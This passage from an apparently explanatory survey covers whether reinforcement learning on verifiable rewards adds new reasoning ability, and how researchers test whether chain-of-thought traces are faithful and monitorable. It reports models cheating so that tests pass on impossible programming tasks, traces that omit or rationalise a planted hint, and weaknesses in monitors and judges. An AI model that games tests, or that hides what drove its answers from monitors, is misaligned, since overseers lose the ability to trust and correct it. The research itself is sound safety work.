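Voting and best-of-N choose among finished samples. A more direct test of whether training only makes good traces more common is to change the original model's probabilities by a formula and see whether it then performs like a trained one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each whole response to a power α and rescale, so that the probabilities add up to one again:

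p_α(response) ∝ p(response)^α

Raising α above 1 makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely, which researchers call *sharpening*. Suppose that in the pens example traces A and B are single texts with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and the wrong answers are 40 different texts with probability 0.01 each. With α = 4, trace A's probability rises to 99.8% and trace B's falls to 0.2%. Sharpening uses no verifier. It favours trace A because that was already the most likely response, and it would have favoured a wrong text if one had been more likely. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also points out that a larger α strengthens whichever preference the original model has.

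Sharpening whole responses differs from lowering the *temperature*, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Karan and Du illustrate this with a small example, adapted here. A trace can begin with step a, which leads to one response with probability 0.44, or step b, which leads to two responses with probability 0.28 each. With α = 2, sharpening whole responses gives step a a weight of 0.44² = 0.19 and step b a weight of 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.16, so it favours a. Lowering the temperature squares each step's total probability, giving a 0.44² = 0.19 and b 0.56² = 0.31, so it favours b. Sharpening whole responses thus favours a step that leads to one likely line of reasoning over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

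Computing the sharpened probabilities directly is infeasible because rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only relative probabilities are available. The program writes 192 tokens, then picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It always accepts the new version if it is probable enough relative to the old one, and otherwise accepts it only some of the time. After ten attempts, it writes the next 192 tokens. On MATH-500, this method takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

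Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO trained on MATH problems for comparison, were:

| Score (%) | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Original model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Original model, sharpened responses | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

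Sharpening comes close to GRPO in mathematics and science and beats it in programming, which this GRPO run didn't train on. Most of the gain comes from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. The largest advantage over GRPO, nearly 60 points on HumanEval, came with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but part of that gap reflects a poor training run, because GRPO had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

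The sampler may also work for a different reason from the one its theory gives. Talwar and colleagues found that at realistic budgets it behaves mostly like hill climbing, accepting changes that raise the probability. They found a similar problem in a faster sampler that extends many partial responses together. Its 64 responses had only 6 distinct beginnings. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 70.6% on MATH-500, barely above the simple tree search's 70.0%.

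*Power-SMC* (2026), which introduced the faster sampler, reports that the sampler beat best-of-N in all six comparisons and came within 3 points of GRPO on MATH-500 and GPQA. This conflicts less with Talwar and colleagues' account than it seems to, because in their results the sampler usually beats ordinary best-of-N on MATH-500 and loses to it on GPQA by less than a point. Only the version of best-of-N that prunes partial traces nearly matches the sampler in mathematics.

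Talwar and colleagues tested the sharpened distribution by fine-tuning models to match it closely. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave the best results of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA. For the version without instruction training, the outputs collapsed into very short texts, a known problem with scoring by total probability. The approximate samplers avoid this collapse because they don't reach the sharpened distribution.

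The gap between sharpening and training is larger on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. On AIME it gave no consistent gain over ordinary low-temperature sampling, and the trained models scored 6 to 14 points higher than the sampler. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Even on MATH-500, sharpening Qwen3-4B-Base recovered only 18% of the gain from training. Unlike Karan and Du's first row, their comparison starts from samples at a temperature of 0.6, so it doesn't count the easy gains from a lower temperature as gains from sharpening.

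Sharpening can also interfere with the other searches. According to *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026), less varied samples give best-of-N less to choose from, and they may repeat the same wrong answer, which voting then selects.

### How pass@k measures what a model could find

A failed search doesn't show that the model lacked the answer, because the search may have chosen badly. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is right. If a model solves a question with probability p per sample, then:

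pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5%, pass@1 is 5%, pass@16 is 56% and pass@64 is 96%. On a benchmark, pass@k is the average over all questions. It measures performance but doesn't provide a way to get answers, since picking out the right sample requires a verifier.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose the original model solves each of two questions in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. If training raises the success rate to 60% on the first question and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises to 30%, but average pass@64 falls to 50%, so the trained model is worse for someone who can sample 64 answers and check them.

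### The case that training adds nothing new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared original models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In nearly every setting, the trained models led at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and versions of these that other researchers had trained using GRPO. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

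During one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and found only small differences. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the original's did not close the gap between the two models at large k. However, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model distilled by fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat the original at every k, presumably because the traces contained reasoning that the original would not have written.

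Guessing cannot explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests, but a model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics question may guess the answer. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the successful traces on GSM8K questions that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The original model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were 5 of 6 for the original model and 4 of 6 for the trained one, but six questions are too few to compare the models. Other researchers responded with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if its trace is valid.

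Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' traces were already present in the original models. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's tokens on average. Under the original model, the trained model's traces had about the same perplexity as the lower-perplexity traces that the original model generated itself. They checked only two AIME problems, with 16 traces per model for each.

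An average over tokens can also hide a few unlikely choices. If the original model gives 960 tokens in a 1,000-token trace a probability of 0.95 each and the other 40 a probability of 0.1 each, the trace's perplexity is only about 1.15, close to the minimum of 1. Yet the original model would make all 40 of those unlikely choices only about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. It might still reach the same answer through other choices, which is why pass@k is better evidence than perplexity.

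Later studies partly confirm the crossover. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted the questions on which models gained or lost a verified success after training, and overall more questions lost one. In some trained models, the choice of tokens became less certain while the final answers became more alike, so varied wording doesn't guarantee varied solutions. Zhang and colleagues took 512 samples per AIME problem from each of their models:

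| pass@k (%) | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| The same model after GRPO | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| The same model after GRPO | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

The original models match or slightly outperform the trained ones only at k = 256. In practice, the 4-billion-parameter original would need more than 100 samples and a reliable verifier to match its trained copy.

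### The case that training can go beyond the original model

*ProRL* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if training lasts long enough. This is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found, because they tested particular training runs and left open whether much larger ones would overtake the original model.

Ordinary RLVR might not find reasoning that search over the original model would miss, because it learns nothing from questions on which every attempt fails, and those are the questions that most need a new approach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that the limit comes from how standard training presents problems. A curriculum that begins with easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones above zero, and the usual update can then learn from them.

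Studies of *composition*, where a model must combine skills it learned separately, test this more directly because researchers control what the model has practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary problems, joined so that the answer to one became an input to the other. On test problems with three parts, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.4%, against 40.3% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78.4%, against 58.5%. The skill therefore extended to longer chains, but these are averages over eight attempts, and the original model might still have solved the problems given hundreds.

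Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After training, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with some lopsided ones. A pass@k curve would not show any of this, because it depends only on whether answers are right.

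Other experiments found no such transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed on problems that needed both. On problems that needed a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a reason for the disagreement. Models that had seen two-part problems during fine-tuning learned to solve problems of three to five parts through reinforcement learning, while models that had only the separate skills didn't improve. Reinforcement learning may therefore work only if the model has already seen a few examples of combining skills, although this result comes from one family of artificial problems.

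The most dramatic evidence for discovery comes from experiments on artificial programming tasks, where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly began to succeed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. However, we would also expect a sudden rise if the original model had a tiny chance of success that training eventually began to amplify, since each success makes the next more likely.

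Sampling alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a question, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. A model with a success rate of 0.1% would solve the question within 256 attempts only 23% of the time. Calling an ability "new" can therefore mean only that the original model's success rate was too low to detect in a stated number of attempts. By that definition, the composition experiments are reasonable evidence that training can add abilities when it has suitable problems and some early successes. Yue and colleagues' results show that the common training recipe often did not add abilities when applied to ordinary mathematics problems.

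### Rewards that use no correct answers

If training mostly makes existing reasoning more common, it might work without correct answers to check against. Several methods try this. TTRL takes a majority vote among the model's own answers and rewards every rollout that matches the winning answer. Intuitor rewards the model's confidence in what it writes, and entropy minimisation trains the model to be less uncertain about the next token.

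Rewarding a model's own confidence is closely related to sharpening. Suppose training maximises a reward R minus β times the drift from the original model p, the same kind of penalty that GRPO uses. The best possible policy then gives each response a probability proportional to p · exp(R/β). Talwar and colleagues take the logarithm of the original model's own probability as the reward, with a suitable scale:

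R = β(α − 1) · log p, which gives p · exp(R/β) = p · p^(α − 1) = p^α

After training, the model's outputs follow exactly the sharpened distribution, without the repeated rewriting that Karan and Du's sampler uses. Such a reward can therefore help only where the original model already tends to favour right answers. A majority reward has the same limit. If five of eight attempts give the answer 8 and it is right, rewarding the majority answer produces the same update as using a verifier. If the five agree on a wrong answer, training makes that answer more common.

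Whether these rewards work therefore depends on the model and the questions. Qwen3-4B-Base is right about 71% of the time on MATH-500, so its majority answers there should mostly be right. On the AIME problems its majority answer was wrong more than 80% of the time. Talwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence rewards matched RLVR on the kind of problem used in training, and a result in which a single training example recovered most of the gain from thousands.

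Random rewards contain no information about the answer or the model's confidence. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that they greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500, as did deliberately wrong rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing.

With a random reward, the plain policy gradient averages to zero, because each trace's probability is as likely to be raised as lowered. GRPO's clipping can break this symmetry. Under the usual limits, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.9 to 1, but clipping stops pushing it down once it has fallen to 0.72. The probabilities of likely tokens can therefore drift upwards even under a random reward, strengthening the model's existing tendencies.

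Strengthening existing habits would raise scores only for models whose habits are useful. Shao, Li and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math often writes computer code in its traces and is more accurate when it does so, although it cannot run the code. Training made it write code more often, even when the rewards were random. Models that didn't write code, or weren't helped by writing it, had nothing comparable to gain.

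Another explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the test questions were in the model's pre-training data. Training would then help the model recall answers it had memorised. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by giving models only the opening part of benchmark questions. Qwen2.5 models could often complete and answer MATH-500 questions, but not those from a newer benchmark. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, correct rewards brought steady gains and random ones did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorisation shortcuts that training activates.

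Both explanations could be true, since a model may have both memorised questions and useful habits. Both are reasons to be careful with results that rest on Qwen2.5 models and older benchmarks, including much of the evidence for sharpening. The starting model also matters when the rewards are correct. In Karan and Du's experiments, GRPO with correct answers raised Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's score on MATH-500 only from 40.0% to 40.6%.

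### What changes inside a trace and inside the model

To find out which changes produce the gain, Zhang and colleagues combined their original and trained 4-billion-parameter models. At each position, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token, and everywhere else they sampled from the original. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the combination scored 18.4% on AIME, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

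A few choices can have large effects because the original model continues from each one. Responses from the combination averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the original model's 3,248. The opening "Alright" accounts for part of the improvement, but the later choices added another 5.2 points. Using the original model's most likely token at the same positions gave less than a third of that gain.

Reflective words such as "Wait" did not explain the rest. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the original model 0.3 times, but when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into the original model's traces, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In successful responses to problems that the original model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The benefit seems to depend on making the right change at the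 right point, which is also a reason to doubt that DeepSeek's counts of "wait" measured better reasoning.

The combination also solved more of the AIME problems at k = 256 than the trained model did, 67.5% against 61.4%. Its lead over the original model's 61.6% could be due to chance. The combination runs two models at every step, so the comparison equalises the number of attempts but not the amount of computation. Still, the result suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@k curve indicates, and that much of the loss of variety is avoidable.

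*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces that loss to the beginning of a solution. In Countdown, training changed the probabilities of opening moves 11 to 16 times as much as those of later moves, and the trained models could still carry out approaches they no longer used. Changes aimed at the opening restored up to 38% of the lost solutions without lowering pass@1. The opening may therefore explain most of the lost variety, even though later choices explained more of the accuracy gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

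In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes in the internal activations of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model, using 13 versions saved from steps 200 to 2,600 of its reinforcement learning. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, rather than falling.

Bangera and Gupta then planted a mistake in an early step of problems the model had solved, by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operation or changing the size of a result. The model wrote the rest of the solution, and they trained probes to detect the mistake from the model's activations at a later step that used the wrong number. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen altered case above an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. For the mistake of adding 3, AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84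 across all 13 versions, with no clear trend. The other mistakes gave similar results.

A flat result could mean the probes were too weak to detect any change. To check this, Bangera and Gupta used the same method to tell early versions of the model from late ones. It worked well at the final answer, with an AUROC of 0.93, but was close to chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that training changed which outputs the model produced but not its internal representation of arithmetic mistakes.

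This supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The earliest version tested had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what the model was like before training or what changed during those steps. The pass@256 figures come from 128 problems, so the rise is only about three problems. A model could also learn to choose better steps without getting any better at representing mistakes, and a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Bangera and Gupta limit their claims to one small model and one kind of arithmetic.

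## How can one tell whether a trace shows how the answer was reached?

The experiments described so far mostly count right answers, which does not show how the model reached them. Nobody can yet read a model's computation in full, so researchers cannot check a trace against it. They instead test whether the steps are correct, whether changing the trace changes the answer, whether the trace mentions an influence that the researchers planted, whether it helps a reader predict the model's other answers, and whether a monitor can use it to detect a particular kind of behaviour.

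### Checking the steps

The most direct way is to check whether each step is valid. The checker can be a person (as in Uesato and colleagues' study), a program that recomputes equations, or a language model acting as judge. A good checker rejects trace B and accepts traces A and D, but it must also accept trace C because C has the same words as A.

Checking steps one at a time also misses steps that are absent. "There are 12 pens, so the total is 8" contains no false step, but it leaves out the whole calculation. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) therefore distinguish "causality" (each step follows from the earlier ones) from "coverage" (the important steps are present). Despite its name, causality here depends only on the text, not on whether the model used the step.

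### Changing the trace

If a model uses its trace, changing the trace should sometimes change the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in several ways:

- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gave its final answer, the remaining sentences made no difference to it.
- They had another model rewrite one sentence with a mistake in it, then let the original model continue from there. In one question about television ownership, changing 24% to 20% led the model to a different final answer.
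- They had another model paraphrase the beginning of the trace. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried information a human reader could not see.
- They replaced the trace with rows of dots. If accuracy stayed high, the model might be using the extra tokens for computation that the trace does not show.

The tests used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. How much the answers depended on the trace had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. On one set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, but the answers depended on it more than on any other set except algebra. Paraphrasing the trace left accuracy almost unchanged, and using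 dots in place of a trace did not raise it, so neither a code hidden in the wording nor the extra tokens seemed to explain the benefit in that model.

In the pens example, editing a step changes the answer in traces A and B, but not in trace C. If the first line of trace B gives 10 instead of 9, for instance, its final answer becomes 9. Editing can therefore show whether the model used a trace, but not whether the reasoning in it is good.

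An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. In trace D, the spare lines can hide the effect of an edit. A model may also correct the planted mistake. In both cases the model is using its trace, although the test suggests that it isn't.

A newer method, *unlearning*, changes the model instead of the text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes how researchers train the model so that it is unlikely to produce one step of its trace, then ask it the question again without having it write a trace. If the answer changes, the model probably used what the step expressed to reach its original answer. The method works only on questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace.

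Unlearning and editing can give opposite results for trace C. If the model had silently divided the pens into packs before writing anything, unlearning that step could change its answer, but editing the text would not. If it had remembered the answer, neither would change it.

### Planting a hint

Even a trace that the model needs may omit something that influenced the answer, as Bürger and colleagues found with medical diagnoses. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested for such omissions by putting biased worked examples before a question, and found cases where the answer followed the bias but the trace contained a different reason. Anthropic and others have since used the same idea with other hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options.

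Zaman and Srivastava ask a model a multiple-choice question, note its answer, and ask again with a hint that points to another option chosen at random. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option. A trace passes if it mentions the hint and fails if it doesn't.

Suppose a model normally answers 8 to the pens question, but answers 9 when given a note saying that a professor got 9. If it writes "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × 2.25 = 9" without mentioning the professor, the trace fails to show how the answer was reached. A step checker would also flag the trace, because the question gives the price as 2 pounds, but it could not identify where the 2.25 came from.

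The advantage of this test is that researchers know one cause of the answer, because they supplied it. But the test gives no result when the model ignores the hint, and researchers can't use it to assess traces A to D as they stand, because those were produced without hints.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Someone who knows how a model reached one answer should be better at predicting its answers to similar questions. Researchers call this idea *counterfactual simulatability*. According to *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a good explanation should let a reader predict the model's answers to unseen questions, and those predictions should be right.

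A reader may be able to guess those answers without any explanation, however. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore use a second model, the *predictor*, which makes each prediction twice. Both times it sees the original question, the first model's answer and the new question, but only once does it see the explanation. If the predictor's accuracy is a_no without the trace and a_cot with it, the *normalised simulatability gain* is:

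NSG = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

If a trace raises a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the score is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33, so the trace removed a third of the predictor's errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the trace didn't help, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy.

Trace B does well on this measure. Without the trace, a predictor would expect the model to give the correct answer, that 15 pens cost 10 pounds. With it, the predictor can work out that the model will subtract 3 and then 1, and answer 11. Trace A adds nothing on the same question, because the predictor already expected 10. The more a predictor can guess without a trace, the less the trace can add, so *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids using stronger models as predictors.

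Inconsistent answers also limit the score. Lewis-Lim and colleagues give the example of a model that produces one answer to a question in 60% of attempts. No predictor can be right about that question more than 60% of the time, however informative the trace. In the worked example above, if the model gave its usual answer only 80% of the time on every question, accuracy could not exceed 0.80 and the gain could not exceed 0.33.

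A low score can therefore mean that the model answers inconsistently rather than that its traces are uninformative. To tell which, researchers sample the model's answer to each question repeatedly and calculate the score of a hypothetical predictor that always picks the most common answer. This score is the ceiling. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues measured a gain of 35.6% and a ceiling of 77.8%, so inconsistency accounts for about a third of the gap between the measured gain and a perfect score.

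### Detecting a stated property

A safety team may only want to know whether a model cheated, for example, rather than everything that led to its answer. Monitorability concerns this narrower kind of question.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues score monitorability with g-mean², which multiplies the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of the rollouts with the property and correctly clears 80% of those without it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing. Unlike some common measures, g-mean² does not change merely because the property becomes rarer, so researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates.

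To score a monitor, researchers must know which rollouts have the property it is meant to detect. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have cheated. If a hard problem has only a few known methods of solution and an answer that is hard to guess, a model that gets it right almost certainly used one of those methods. The pens question would not work for this, because a model can get 8 without any of the expected steps.

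Planted hints are more difficult, because some answers would have matched the hint anyway. In Guan and colleagues' example, a model guesses at random among four options, so it picks the option that will later be hinted 25% of the time. With the hint, it picks that option 85% of the time. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 0.60 / 0.85 = 71% of the matching answers. The monitor needs to flag only that share to get full marks. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write the correction compactly:

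corrected true positive rate = min(1, share flagged / 0.71)

A monitor that flagged 60% of the matching answers would therefore score 0.85 on this part instead of 0.60. Guan and colleagues then multiply this score by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one with the hint and one without.

The correction is lenient. In the same example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint is responsible for 94% of the matching answers, but the correction puts the share at 71%. A monitor could therefore miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get a perfect score. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing questions where the model would rarely give the hinted answer without the hint.

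Chance can also make a hint appear to have an effect when it has none. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore use 60% of the samples for each question to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to score the monitor.

### When the measures disagree

Traces B and C show how much these measures can differ. Suppose the model behind trace B always subtracts 3 and then 1, while the model behind trace C recalls prices from its training data. Researchers also ask both models about 6, 9, 15 and 18 pens. The first model gets all four wrong, and the second gets only one wrong. When researchers add a note to the original question saying that a professor got 9, the first model still subtracts and answers 8, while the second changes its answer to 9 and writes a calculation to match.

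| Measure | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Answer after a change to the first step | changes | stays at 8 |
| Mention of the planted hint | no result, because the answer stays at 8 | none, so the trace fails |
| Simulatability gain on the other four questions | 1 | 0 |
| Monitor's judgement of whether the model divided the pens into packs | right | wrong |

Trace C gets full marks for validity but does badly on every other measure. Trace B is a better guide to what its model does, even though none of its steps is sound. Averaging the five rows would hide this difference.

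Zaman and Srivastava found similar disagreements in real traces from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took traces that had failed the planted-hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. They could test some of one Llama model's traces by unlearning, and at least half of those had a step that mattered. A Gemma model depended more on the written text and less on the steps they unlearned.

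They argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can record everything a network computes. When they sampled 16 traces, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for the Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the others. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markings.

Whether the cause is compression or something worse matters less to someone who reads only one trace, because a trace that omits the reason the answer changed is misleading either way. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer partly through the trace, for instance by leading the model to write arguments for the hinted option. The answer then depends on those arguments, but they don't show why the model wrote them.

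### Unnatural inputs

Models rarely process traces that someone else has altered, so their output after an edit may be a poor guide to their normal behaviour. Lanham and colleagues found that filling the trace with dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tests, perhaps because the model had not been trained on such text. An answer may therefore change after an edit because the altered text is unfamiliar, even if the answer did not depend on the content of the edited step.

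The paraphrasing test partly checks whether unfamiliar text confuses the model. It also inserts another model's words into the trace, but it had almost no effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar wording alone does not seem to have caused confusion. This result is less reassuring about the test that replaces the trace with dots. Lanham and colleagues did not treat any of their tests as conclusive, because each rules out only one way a trace could mislead.

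Changing the question instead of the trace can cause the same problem. Mayne and colleagues found that one automatic method of editing questions produced records of breast cancer patients with medically inconsistent details. They instead use pairs of real records that differ in at most two features, such as two heart patients of different ages. This works well for tables of data, but suitable pairs are harder to find for open-ended questions.

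### Influences that nobody planted

A trace that mentions a professor's opinion may still leave out every other influence on the answer. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models follow planted hints less often, so there are fewer cases to score.

Planted hints may also make monitoring look easier than it is. Yan and Hewitt point out that a trace often mentions a hint that appears in the prompt, so a monitor can succeed by matching the two. Guan and colleagues checked for this with handwritten traces that mentioned the hint but reached the hinted answer for another reason, and their monitors seldom flagged them. Yan and Hewitt avoid the problem by giving the same prompts to two models trained with different rewards, so that the monitor has no hint to match.

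In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for what influences a model's responses in ordinary conversations. An investigating model picks out an odd response, then edits the prompt and samples again to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B misstated which numbers a short function could return. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. A researcher writing a list of hints to test would be unlikely to think of this influence. The team also found many behaviours in reasoning models whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible trace.

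Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that describe a model's activations and asked it whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. In the main tests, none of the tools improved its predictions over the transcript alone for either model. The tools usually described both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

Simulatability measures whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to related questions, so researchers don't have to guess in advance what influenced the model. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. Most of the results concern explanations written for users, but the conclusion also held for reasoning traces. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help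 Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with human users as well as models.

Much of this benefit may come from having any plausible explanation. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family). It fell in all five model families, so a model's own explanation does seem to contain something extra, but roughly nine tenths of the gain remained without it.

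Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Neither version gave the model an obvious reason to conceal anything, so the average gains may not apply to a model that has such a reason.

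### Mistakes by judges

Most of these measures rely on a language model to check steps, recognise a mention of a hint or act as the monitor. Mittal and Arike tested three language-model judges on 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. They replaced one step in each solution with a plausible rewrite that did not follow from the earlier steps. When shown that step and the ones before it, the judges caught the error 83% to 95% of the time, but they also rejected 10% to 30% of the original, correct steps.

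Even the judge with the fewest false alarms, o4-mini, can flag more good steps than bad ones. It caught 92% of bad steps and rejected 10.4% of good ones, so if 5 steps in 100 are bad, it will flag about 5 bad steps and 10 good ones. Given whole solutions, the three judges found fault with 40% to 55% of the correct ones, and identified the exact step that Mittal and Arike had changed in 56% to 68% of the altered ones. They also gave high marks for completeness when 70% of the middle steps were missing. Newer judges may do better, but researchers would need to test them in the same way before relying on them.

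Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which open-weight models had switched to a hinted wrong answer. A search for set phrases found that 74.4% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The figure was 82.6% when a panel of three model judges followed the same search, and 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. The ranking of the models also changed with the method, and Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve with the panel but seventh with Claude.

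The gap between the panel and Claude was widest for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion. The panel accepted 97% of those traces and Claude 54%. Young attributes the gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. A trace might include a professor's view and a statement that the model will solve the problem independently, then end with the professor's answer. Whether that counts as acknowledging the hint depends partly on the definition, so a better judge would not remove the disagreement. Young recommends that researchers report results from several judges and publish the judges' instructions.

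This problem affects simulatability less because each prediction is checked against the model's own answer to the new question. A weak predictor can still fail to use a good trace, which is one reason Mayne and colleagues average over five predictors.

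## Do rewards for right answers produce sound and informative traces?

Researchers have used these measures to test how rewarding right answers affects the traces. An outcome reward gives the same score to two rollouts with the same answer, but it may still favour sound reasoning overall, because sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often.

### Why sound reasoning might win

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this idea into a proof. Suppose half of a model's traces for a question are valid and half are not, and that valid traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and invalid ones 30%. The average reward is 0.6, so valid traces have an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3 and invalid ones 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, 0.49, which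 gives about +0.61 and −0.61. Before that division, the general formulas are:

valid traces: (1 − v)(α − β)

invalid traces: −v(α − β)

Here v is the share of traces that are valid, and α and β are the success rates of valid and invalid traces. If α is larger than β, training makes valid traces more likely on average. Wen and colleagues assume α is larger because pre-training on a huge amount of text should give a model some grasp of logic.

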